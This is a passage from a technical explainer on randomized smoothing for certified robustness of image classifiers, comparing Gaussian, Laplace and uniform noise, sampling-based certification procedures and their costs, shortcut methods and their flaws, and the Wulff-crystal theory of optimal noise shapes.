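R = (F⁻¹(p_A) − F⁻¹(p_B))/2.

This is the Gaussian formula with F in place of the normal distribution. For uniform noise it gives λ(p_A − p_B), and for Laplace noise it gives −(b/2) ln(4p_B(1 − p_A)) whenever p_A is above one half and p_B is below it. The Laplace radius is never smaller than the maximum in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*. At σ = 0.5, with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.01, it is 0.98, compared with 0.80 for that maximum.

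### Gaussian noise against an ℓ1 attacker

For Gaussian noise, F⁻¹(p_A) is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the ℓ1 radius has the same formula as the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ2 length of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so the ℓ2 certificate covers every perturbation with an ℓ1 length below R. The ℓ1 radius cannot be larger, because the two lengths are equal when an attacker changes a single colour value, and the worst-case linear classifier from the Gaussian proof changes its answer just beyond R.

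The Gaussian certificate also covers changes that are spread thinly across many pixels and lie far outside the ℓ1 ball. Comparing the three noises by ℓ1 radius alone leaves out this protection.

### The radii at equal variance

Yang and colleagues match the noises by variance so that each adds the same average squared disturbance to a colour value. At σ = 1, the uniform scale is λ = 1.73 and the Laplace scale is b = 0.71, and the certified ℓ1 radii are:

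| p_A | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Laplace | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |

For other noise levels, every entry is multiplied by σ, so the ranking at a given p_A doesn't change. Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a p_A of about 0.93, and Laplace noise does so above about 0.95. Between these values, Gaussian noise gives a slightly larger radius than either. At p_A = 0.94, the radii are 1.55 for Gaussian noise, 1.52 for uniform and 1.50 for Laplace.

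The tails of the distributions explain the reversal. Laplace noise produces more very small values and more very large ones than Gaussian noise of the same variance. It falls within half a standard deviation of zero 51% of the time, compared with 38% for Gaussian noise and 29% for uniform noise. It falls more than three standard deviations from zero 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for Gaussian noise and never for uniform noise. R is the point below which the noise falls with probability p_A, so the many small values shorten the radius when p_A is moderate, and the long tail lengthens it when p_A is close to 1.

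The growth rates s(p) show the same thing from the attacker's side. At σ = 1, the error mass can rise at these rates per unit of ℓ1 distance:

| Error mass p | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Laplace | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Under Laplace noise, the error mass can only grow in proportion to its current size, so an attacker makes very slow progress at first if the vote is nearly unanimous. Close to a tie, the attacker progresses more than twice as fast as under uniform noise. Under uniform noise, the rate is constant, so a strong vote does not slow the attacker's initial progress.

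The finite number of samples limits the advantage of Laplace noise when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the certified radius is at most about 6.3σ under Laplace noise, compared with 3.8σ under Gaussian noise and 1.7σ under uniform noise.

The table fixes σ, but someone choosing a noise can vary it. Uniform noise at σ = 1 cannot certify an ℓ1 radius of 2, whereas Laplace noise at the same σ certifies it with a vote of 97%. Uniform noise at σ = 2 needs a vote of only 79%. The choice is therefore between a nearly unanimous vote on moderately noisy images and a smaller majority on much noisier ones. The formulas alone cannot show which is easier to achieve, because a trained network's vote depends on both the type of noise and its scale.

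### Radii above 1

Each of the three ℓ1 radii is the largest that p_A can guarantee, because an attacker might put the whole perturbation into one colour value. But colour values run from 0 to 1, so changing one by more than 1 makes the image invalid. For a radius above 1, the worst case in the proof therefore cannot occur in a valid image.

*Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* derives new formulas that account for the permitted range of input values. A system can reject any input with values outside this range, so the certificate need not cover such inputs. The paper reports significantly larger ℓ1 certificates with the same classifiers and noise.

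For uniform noise with σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the ordinary radius is 1.39, and an attacker can reach it only by changing a single colour value by 1.39. If no value can change by more than 1, the attacker's best option is to change one value by 1 and put the rest of the perturbation into a second. The overlap between the cubes is a product, so splitting the perturbation this way removes less of it. The attacker then needs a total change of 1.54 to force a tie, so the radius grows by 11%, even if every colour value starts at 0 or 1 and can move across the full range.

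## How is the radius computed for a real network, and what does it cost?

All three radius formulas use the top-class probability p_A, but a real system can only estimate it from the network's votes on a finite number of noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues published two procedures that allow for the sampling error. CERTIFY returns a label with a radius, and PREDICT returns only a label but needs far fewer copies.

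### CERTIFY

CERTIFY takes an image, a noise scale σ and a permitted failure probability α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. It has five steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess at c_A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
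4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).
5. Otherwise, abstain.

For Laplace or uniform noise, only the random draws and the radius formula in step 4 change.

The two batches must be separate because a label may come first in a batch partly by luck, and measuring its share of the vote on the same batch would inflate the estimate. A wrong guess in step 1 may prevent certification, but it does not weaken the guarantee. If the guessed label is not g's answer, its true share is at most one half, so the bound from step 3 exceeds one half with probability at most α.

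Step 3 uses a bound that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If the guessed label receives k of n votes, the bound is the value of p_A at which k or more votes would occur with probability exactly α. At any lower value, a count this high would occur less than once in a thousand runs. The bound is valid for any number of copies because the calculation uses the binomial distribution directly, without a normal approximation.

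In the panda example, f labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" at σ = 0.5. The bound and the radii then depend on the number of copies as follows:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A | Gaussian, ℓ2 radius | Laplace, ℓ1 radius | Uniform, ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
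| No sampling error | 0.900 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

For a vote like this one, 10,000 copies give almost the same radius as 100,000. Using 100,000 matters mainly when the vote is close to unanimous.

The 0.1% failure probability, α, applies to each image separately. On average, up to ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could therefore receive a radius that is too large. Cohen and colleagues found that the choice of α made little difference to certified accuracy.

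### PREDICT

A deployed system may need only g's answer, not a radius. PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies and counts the votes for the two most frequent labels. It returns the leading label if two equally likely labels would split the same number of votes at least as unevenly with probability at most α, and abstains otherwise. It returns a label other than g's answer with probability at most α.

If the noisy copies of an image receive only two different labels, PREDICT abstains unless the more common label gets at least 67 votes out of 100, or about 51.7% of 10,000. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, and PREDICT labelled 65% of the test images correctly.

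With enough noisy copies of the image, PREDICT can return a label even when the leading label has no absolute majority. CERTIFY has to abstain in that case because it uses the short form of the radius formula, which requires a majority.

### How the number of copies limits the radius

The most favourable result in step 2 is a unanimous vote. If p_A were equal to p, all n votes would agree with probability pⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value at which pⁿ = α, or

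p = α^(1/n).

For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993. No image can receive a larger radius than this value allows, even if f returns the same label everywhere. The largest possible radii, in multiples of σ, are:

| Noisy copies | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ℓ1 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian, ℓ1 or ℓ2 | 1.50 | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 | 4.35 |
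| Laplace, ℓ1 | 1.42 | 3.03 | 4.66 | 6.28 | 7.91 |

More copies raise the Gaussian and Laplace limits but have almost no effect on the uniform one. At 100,000 copies, the uniform limit is already within 0.02% of its ceiling, λ.

For Laplace noise, each tenfold increase in n raises the limit on the radius by about 1.6σ, because the radius depends on the logarithm of the error mass, and ten times as many unanimous votes cut the largest possible error mass by a factor of ten. Gaussian tails shrink faster, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say a Gaussian radius of 4σ needs roughly 100,000 copies, though their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would need 24 million.

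With only 100 copies, the three limits are nearly equal, and the long tail of Laplace noise brings no advantage.

### The cost of a certificate

On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, CERTIFY took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network. At that speed, the 500 ImageNet images in their test took about 15 hours. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that all 50,000 images of the standard ImageNet test would take more than 1,500 hours. Certifying a Gaussian radius of 5σ would take over seven hours for a single image.

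Certification is still slow on newer hardware, because researchers also use larger networks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on NVIDIA A100 processors with a vision transformer, a newer and larger type of network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, even a compact network needed 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image.

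Nearly all of this time goes into running f, so the cost is about the same for all three noises. (One kind of ℓ1 certificate avoids random sampling altogether.)

### Stopping as soon as the votes suffice

Often the question is only whether an image can be certified at one particular radius, and answering it may take far fewer copies. A Gaussian radius of σ requires p_A to exceed 0.841, which 40 unanimous votes are enough to prove at α = 0.001. An ℓ1 radius of σ takes 30 unanimous votes under uniform noise and 54 under Laplace noise. At 3σ, Laplace noise needs about 960 unanimous votes and Gaussian noise about 5,100, while uniform noise cannot certify that radius at all.

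These counts assume that n is fixed in advance. If we recalculated the Clopper–Pearson bound after every copy and stopped as soon as it was high enough, each check would be another chance for a lucky run to mislead us, and the total failure probability would exceed α. A confidence sequence provides a bound after every copy and keeps the probability that any of these bounds is wrong to at most α, so a user can check after each copy and stop at any point.

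Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, developed two confidence sequences for smoothing. One divides α among successive checks (a "union bound"). The other treats each vote as a bet against the hypothesis that p_A is too low. If the hypothesis is true, the winnings ever reach 1/α times the stake with probability at most α, so reaching that level is sufficient evidence against it. Voráček compared both with an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues. The average numbers of copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was certifiable at a given ℓ2 radius were:

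| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Union bound | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

The averages are low because most images are easy to decide. Either sequence can still need very many copies if p_A is very close to the required value. Voráček also constructed a confidence interval for a fixed n that is strictly stronger than Clopper–Pearson.

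Even with these savings, the guarantee holds for each image with probability 1 − α. Lin and colleagues timed the betting method at 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, about a fifth of the time for ordinary sampling. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 45.6% with betting and 45.4% with ordinary sampling.

### Certificates that hold on average

Several methods published in 2026 reduce certification to only one network run. Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a noise-free image how f would vote on noisy copies of it. The training data are vote counts, which the user has to collect beforehand by ordinary sampling.

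The surrogate's prediction may be too high, so Park and colleagues subtract a safety margin, which they set by conformal calibration. They run f on noisy copies of held-out images and record, for each image, how far the surrogate's estimate of the top-class probability exceeds the Clopper–Pearson bound computed from f's votes. To make the margin large enough for 90% of new images, they use roughly the 90th percentile of these gaps. If the surrogate predicts 0.95 and the margin is 0.05, the system uses 0.90, which gives a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5.

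The argument works because a new image from the same source as the calibration images is equally likely to have any rank among them. The stated probability is therefore an average over images and calibration sets. It may be much too optimistic for an unusual image or a rare class.

In the main comparison, Park and colleagues allowed the bound to fail with probability 25%, the same as for ordinary sampling. They also tested stricter levels for the bound, down to 1%. Sampling draws new noise each time, and its failure probability applies to every image, but the surrogate always returns the same number for the same image, so running the system again will not correct a radius that is too large.

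With this allowance, RRISE labelled 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with a positive radius, compared with 70.9% for sampling with 10,000 copies. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, the shares were 27.4% and 28.0%. Including the computation needed to collect its training data, RRISE used less computation than fixed sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 images. Compared with two adaptive sampling methods on CIFAR-10, it saved computation only after about 200,000 images.

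More seriously, the certificate describes g, but the system returns the surrogate's label. If the radius at a clean image is positive, the two labels agree there with the stated probability, and g keeps its label throughout the ball. But the surrogate is an ordinary network that runs once on the image, without noise, and the proof does not limit how a small perturbation could change its output. An attacked image also comes from a different source than the calibration images, so the guarantee does not apply to the surrogate's answer on it.

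Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) address this problem with what they call proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. Their proxy runs f on one noisy copy of the image and approves the image if the score for the predicted label exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the ordinary certificate on 200 to 500 clean, unlabelled images. Approving an image can be dangerous only if the image fails this certificate, so they choose the lowest threshold that keeps such approvals rare enough.

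They want at most 5% of inputs to be approved by mistake even after an attack. Since the proxy's input includes Gaussian noise, the smoothing theorem limits how much a perturbation of length r can raise the approval rate. To keep the rate below 5% under attack, the rate on clean images must be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. At r = 0.75, the calibration rule would need about 1,200 images before it could approve anything, so the single-copy proxy has no results at that radius.

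On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | Network runs per image | Certified accuracy at 0.14 | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 56.1% | 47.6% |
| Proxy certificate | 51 | 48.5% | 28.0% |

The proxy uses 50 of its 51 runs to choose the label by vote. If the system uses the ordinary certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, it certifies about as many images at radius 0.14 as ordinary smoothing does, and averages 829 runs per image.

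The 5% is again an average over images, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can be higher in rare classes. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, as it did at radius 0.14, up to 9% of the approvals could be wrong. The measured rate of false approvals was lower, at 2.3% of all inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where occasional errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

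### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, uses a calculation instead of noisy copies of the image. (The name refers to the Laplace approximation in Bayesian statistics, not to Laplace noise.) The method runs the network once on the clean image, replaces every layer except the last with a linear approximation around that image, and treats the last layer's weights as slightly uncertain. This gives an approximate normal distribution for the scores that the network would assign to the labels under noise.

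The method then converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, and draws 100,000 such lists. It calculates the share of lists in which the leading label has the highest probability. It then uses a Clopper–Pearson bound on that share in the usual radius formula, in place of the bound on p_A.

This bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists. With more draws, the bound approaches the leading label's share under the Dirichlet distribution, which may be far above p_A. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing does not subtract a proven upper bound on the difference between that share and p_A, which a valid certificate would require.

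Lin and colleagues prove a bound on one part of the approximation error, the step from normal scores to the Dirichlet distribution. The bound assumes that the scores vary little under noise and contains a constant whose value they do not calculate. They do not include it in the radius calculation. The bound also does not cover the error from approximating the network as linear. They derive that approximation for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28.

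Their own measurements suggest that the error is very large. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with 110-layer networks trained without noise, they report these certified accuracies:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling real votes | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

With 100,000 real votes, the bound on p_A is close to the true value, so the sampling results show that the correct label wins a majority under noise for only about 8% of the images. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing returns the correct label with a bound above one half for 85% of the images. If both rows describe the same network, as the set-up implies, the Laplace-Bridged bound exceeds the true p_A for most images, and the radii are not valid certificates for g.

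The same objection applies to the 81.0% certified accuracy reported for uniform noise on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3. Sampling real votes gave 9.1% for a network trained without noise and 29.2% for one trained with it. The calculation also uses only the variance of the noise, so at equal σ it gives the same estimate of p_A for uniform, Laplace and Gaussian noise. Lin and colleagues derive their theory for Gaussian noise and leave other distributions to future work. Their ℓ1 figures are therefore not evidence of which noise certifies more images.

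The reported times fall from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 691 to 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. But the shorter times are for computing an approximation without a valid error bound.

### Discarding noisy copies

Another shortcut uses the real votes but discards any noisy copy on which f has low confidence, then takes a majority among the rest. This tends to produce larger majorities, but *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that inserting them into the usual formula can give a wrong radius.

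Suppose the filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies, and 90% of the remaining ones receive the label "panda". Only 9% of all the noisy copies then fall in the region where f is confident and returns "panda". The Gaussian proof limits how fast the probability of a fixed region can change as the image moves, so it applies to the 9%. It doesn't apply directly to the 90%, which is a ratio whose denominator, the share of copies that survive the filter, also changes as the image moves.

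Khilji and colleagues give an example in which the image is a single number and σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if it falls below −1, where f returns label 0, or above 1, where f returns label 1. At x = −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1. Label 0 therefore has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, however, the vote is tied at x = 0, and label 1 wins at x = 0.01, which is only 0.11 away.

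More extreme filters make the error worse. If the filter keeps only copies below −3 or above 3, then at x = −0.34 label 0 has about 90% of the retained votes. The formula gives a radius of about 1.3, but the boundary is still at 0, only 0.34 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any retained majority below 100%, some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the input. The retained shares alone therefore cannot guarantee any positive radius.

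The correction is to keep the discarded copies in the denominator. Let s_A be the share of all noisy copies that survive the filter with the leading label, and s_B the same share for the runner-up. The certified radius is then

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.184) = −0.9 and Φ⁻¹(0.136) = −1.1, so R = 0.1, the exact distance to the boundary. The system's answers stay the same because dividing all shares by the same number does not change their order. The correction needs no additional network runs.

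The uncorrected ratio is safe if the filter keeps a fixed convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two retained points stays inside it. A filter that keeps confident copies usually fails this condition because it leaves gaps between the regions of different labels. For some filters with gaps, Khilji and colleagues derive another valid certificate from a limit on how widely the retained copies spread. They tested it on 2,000 images with a filter designed to satisfy that limit. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, their certificate certified 892 images correctly, compared with 725 for the formula above and 948 for ordinary smoothing without a filter.

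The error also occurs in released code. AuditVotes, a smoothing system from 2026, discards noisy copies on which the network's highest score is 0.9 or less and computes the radius from only the remaining votes. Khilji and colleagues ran its CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 60.1% with the uncorrected calculation and 32.0% with the corrected one.

They also searched for actual failures around 128 images chosen without looking at the network's output. For 12 of these, fresh samples confirmed that the label changed inside the claimed radius. In the same test on CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing without a filter certified 39.2% of the images at radius 0.5, more than the corrected calculation with the filter. When Khilji and colleagues compared nine filter thresholds on separate development images, discarding nothing worked best.

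## Which noise suits which norm in theory?

The three noises differ in how fast their densities fall and in the shape of their level sets. Gaussian level sets are spheres, Laplace level sets have the shape of the ℓ1 ball (a diamond in two dimensions), and uniform noise fills a cube. To find the best shape for a given norm, Yang and colleagues compared shapes of equal volume and looked for the one under which the error mass (the share of votes against c_A) grows most slowly when the attacker makes the worst possible small change.

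### Noise spread evenly over a shape

Suppose the noise is uniform on a set S of volume 1. A perturbation δ shifts this set to S + δ. For the worst f, the error mass grows by exactly the volume of S + δ that lies outside S, as with the cube in the uniform proof.

For a small shift of a convex shape, this volume is the ℓ2 length of the shift times the size of the shape's shadow in that direction. In two dimensions, the size of the shadow is the shape's width perpendicular to the shift.

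Measured at right angles to its movement, a square of area 1 with sides parallel to the axes is 1 wide when it moves along an axis and 1.41 wide when it moves along a diagonal. A disc of area 1 is 1.13 wide in every direction. If an ℓ1 attacker changes one of the two values by 0.01, the shifted square no longer covers 0.01 of its original area, and the shifted disc no longer covers 0.0113. If the attacker instead changes both values by 0.005, the diagonal shift is only 0.0071 long, so the square again loses 0.01. The square loses the same area however the attacker divides the change between the two values.

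The diamond is the same square turned by 45 degrees. Changing one value moves it along an axis, and its width at right angles to that axis is 1.41, so a change of 0.01 removes an area of 0.0141.

The table gives the area lost per unit of perturbation, in the attacker's best direction for each norm:

| Shape of area 1 | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
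| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The best noise shape is different for each norm. An ℓ∞ attacker gains most by changing both values by the full amount, which is a diagonal shift. The diamond is best against this attacker because it is narrowest in that direction.

### The Wulff crystal

In higher dimensions there are too many shapes to compare one by one, but physicists have solved a closely related problem. The surface energy of a crystal depends on which way each face points, and in 1901 George Wulff proposed the shape that has the least total surface energy for a given volume. The simplest case is a soap bubble, which is a sphere because its surface energy is the same in every direction.

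In smoothing, the volume that leaves S corresponds to the energy. The volume leaving through a small patch of the boundary is the patch's area times n·δ if n·δ is positive, where n is the outward unit normal. As before, the worst δ is at a corner of the norm's ball. An ℓ1 corner is a change to a single value, and an ℓ∞ corner is a change of the full amount, up or down, to every value. The ℓ2 ball is round, so every point on its surface counts as a corner.

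When we average over the corners y, each patch contributes half the average of |n·y| per unit of area, which depends only on the patch's orientation. Yang and colleagues use the same average to define the Wulff crystal of a norm. They write ‖x‖\* for the average of |x·y| over the corners, and the crystal is the set of points z for which x·z ≤ 1 whenever ‖x‖\* ≤ 1.

A classical theorem in geometry shows that no other shape of the same volume as the crystal loses less volume on average over the attacker's corners. A certificate has to cover the worst corner, where any shape loses at least as much volume as it does on average. The crystal is symmetric and loses the same volume in every corner direction, so its worst case equals its average, and no other shape of that volume can have a better worst case. The proof also covers shapes that are not convex.

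### Why the cube beats the diamond for ℓ1

The crystal is a sphere for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ1. The best noise therefore has the shape of the norm's ball for ℓ2 but not for ℓ1, where that shape would favour Laplace noise.

With d colour values, the ℓ1 weight of a patch is proportional to |n₁| + … + |n_d|. This sum is smallest, at 1, when the patch faces along an axis, as every face of the cube does. It is largest, at √d, when all the components of n are equal in size, as they are on every face of the diamond.

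In two dimensions the square and the diamond both have a perimeter of 4, so only the orientation matters. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and in that many dimensions a diamond of volume 1 has far less surface than a cube of the same volume, about 301 units compared with 6,144. But each unit of the diamond's surface accounts for 55 times as much lost volume, so the diamond still loses 2.71 times as much volume as the cube.

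### The ℓ∞ crystal is nearly a sphere

For ℓ∞ the crystal is a diamond in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve identical diamond faces, in three. In higher dimensions it has no simple description, but one can construct it by taking every list of d entries that are each +1 or −1, multiplying each list by its own number from 0 to 1, and adding the results. For CIFAR-10 there are 2³⁰⁷² such lists, and Yang and colleagues note that it is hard to sample from such a shape.

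A sphere does almost as well as the crystal. The surface energy of a patch depends on the average of |n·y| when the entries of y are random signs. If n is spread over many colour values, n·y is close to a standard normal variable, and the average is about 0.8 whatever the direction. Over all orientations, it ranges only from 0.71 to 1. The surface energy is therefore nearly the same everywhere, and the crystal fits between two spheres whose radii differ by a factor of √2.

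Yang and colleagues calculate that the sphere and the crystal lose volume at the same rate, 1.65√d, as d grows. They call this a claim rather than a theorem because the rate for the crystal relies on an approximation they checked only numerically.

For 3,072 colour values, their formulas give these worst-case growth rates:

| Shape of volume 1 | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
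| Cube | 1.00 | 55 | 3,072 |
| Ball | 1.65 | 1.65 | 91 |
| Diamond | 2.71 | 2.71 | 120 |

The cube's advantage in ℓ1 is small compared with its disadvantage in the other two norms. The diamond was the best shape for ℓ∞ in two dimensions, but it is now worse than the ball.

### From shapes to noise distributions

We can view the density of Gaussian or Laplace noise, which is not uniform on any set, as a stack of layers. The layer at height t is the region where the density is at least t. Yang and colleagues prove that, for fixed layer volumes, the error mass grows most slowly near a tie when every layer is a Wulff crystal. The theorem applies to symmetric densities that meet mild smoothness conditions, and a more general version includes uniform noise.

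We can apply this to Laplace noise of scale b on a CIFAR-10 image by replacing each diamond-shaped layer with a cube of the same volume. This gives the noise with density proportional to e^(−‖z‖∞/λ) from the section on ℓ1 radii, with λ = b/1,132. At a tie, the error mass can grow by 0.50/b per unit of ℓ1 distance under Laplace noise and by 0.18/b under the rebuilt noise, which is lower by the same factor of 2.71.

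At equal volume, the rebuilt noise has 23% more variance than the original, so some of its advantage comes from the extra variance. Matching the variances instead reduces the factor from 2.71 to 2.45, and the cube is still clearly better.

The theorem does not determine which cube-shaped noise to choose. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes it as a theoretical justification for treating uniform noise as the best additive noise for ℓ1, but a footnote narrows this to noises with cube-shaped level sets. The narrower reading is correct. At equal variance, the rebuilt noise and uniform noise give ℓ1 radii within 0.1% of each other on CIFAR-10, unless the vote is almost unanimous.

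Another theorem by Yang and colleagues explains why the two are so close. For a given shape and overall amount of noise, it sets a lower limit on the growth rate at a tie. A noise distribution comes close to this limit if the size of the noise hardly varies between draws, as is true of many ordinary distributions in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise is within 0.02% of the limit for spheres.

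Making the noise's size more variable shortens the ℓ1 radius. Yang and colleagues also studied cube-shaped noises with a sharp peak at zero, which produce more copies close to the original image. They multiplied the density e^(−‖z‖∞/λ) by ‖z‖∞^(−j) and matched the variances. By their formulas, the size varies by about 10% between draws when j = 2,972, and the radius is 1.5% shorter. When j = 3,070, the size varies by 71% and the radius is 59% shorter.

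### Why Laplace noise still wins at high p_A

The optimality theorem covers only images with p_A just above one half. At equal variance, however, Laplace noise gives a larger ℓ1 radius than uniform noise once p_A is high enough. The different matching rules are not the reason, because the same reversal occurs at equal volumes. In multiples of b, Laplace noise and its rebuilt version give these ℓ1 radii on CIFAR-10:

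| p_A | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 6.21 |
| Rebuilt with cubes | 0.54 | 1.36 | 2.17 | 2.66 | 2.71 |

The rebuilt noise is better up to a p_A of about 0.96.

If the attacker raises one colour value by a tiny amount ε, the density under Laplace noise rises by a factor of 1 + ε/b at half of all noisy copies. Under the rebuilt noise, it rises by a factor of 1 + 1,132ε/b, but only at the one copy in 6,144 where that value has the largest noise and the noise is positive. The total gain available to the attacker is 0.50ε/b under Laplace noise and 0.18ε/b under the rebuilt noise.

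At a tie, f errs on half of the copies. In the worst case, these include every copy where the density rises, so the attacker gets the whole gain. The cube is best at a tie because it minimizes that gain. If f errs on only 1% of the copies, its errors can still cover every copy where the density rises under the rebuilt noise, and the attacker again gets 0.18ε/b. Under Laplace noise, the errors can cover only a fiftieth of such copies, so the attacker gets 0.01ε/b. The attacker makes slower progress under Laplace noise whenever the error mass is below 18%.

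When p_A is high, how the density falls off matters as much as the shape of its level sets. Gaussian noise and uniform noise on a ball both have spherical level sets, and at equal variance their growth rates at a tie are practically the same. But at p_A = 0.9, the Gaussian certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.28σ and the ball certifies 1.05σ. Even a unanimous vote certifies only 1.35σ with the ball. Yang and colleagues observe more generally that a fatter tail increases the radius at high p_A, as long as the noise stays concentrated around one level set.

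The theorem favours the cube for images that g classifies by a narrow majority, so which part of the theory matters in practice depends on how many such images there are. Yang and colleagues used experiments to study the rest.

### Certifying a norm that the noise does not suit

Uniform noise loses almost all of its certified radius when the attacker's norm changes from ℓ1 to ℓ2. For a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the ℓ1 radius is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A perturbation's ℓ1 length is at most √d times its ℓ2 length, and √3,072 is 55.4, so the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is 0.8/55.4, or about 0.014. Gaussian noise of equal variance has σ = 0.577, and with the same p_A its radius is 0.74 in both norms. Compared with Gaussian noise, uniform noise therefore gives an ℓ1 radius 8% larger but an ℓ2 radius about 50 times smaller.

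Colour values in a stored image move in steps of 1/255. An ℓ2 radius of 0.014 covers a one-step change to at most 13 of the 3,072 values. The Gaussian radius of 0.74 covers a three-step change to every value at once.

The conversion accounts for only a small part of the loss. Calculating the ℓ2 radius for uniform noise directly from the overlap between the two cubes gives 0.018. Uniform noise protects poorly against changes that affect many values, because a noisy copy leaves the cube if even one of its 3,072 values moves out of range. If each value moves by 0.01, less than three steps, the two cubes share only about 0.00002% of their volume, and we can infer almost nothing about the votes at the new image from those at the original.

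Conversion can also give a much smaller radius than a direct derivation, as it does for Laplace noise. At the same variance and p_A, the ℓ1 radius for Laplace noise is 0.66. An ℓ∞ perturbation can change all 3,072 values, so the converted ℓ∞ radius is 0.66 divided by 3,072, or about 0.0002. Yang and colleagues derive an ℓ∞ certificate for Laplace noise directly, and its radius is about 0.0094, some 44 times as large. The conversion covers the case where all 3,072 small changes shift the density of a noisy copy in the same direction. Under Laplace noise, each change raises or lowers the density depending on the sign of the noise on that value, and in a typical copy most of these effects cancel.

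No such cancellation helps uniform noise. The direct ℓ∞ radii for the three noises, all with σ = 0.577 and p_A = 0.9, are:

| Noise | ℓ∞ radius | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0133 | 3.4 |
| Laplace | 0.0094 | 2.4 |
| Uniform | 0.0003 | 0.08 |

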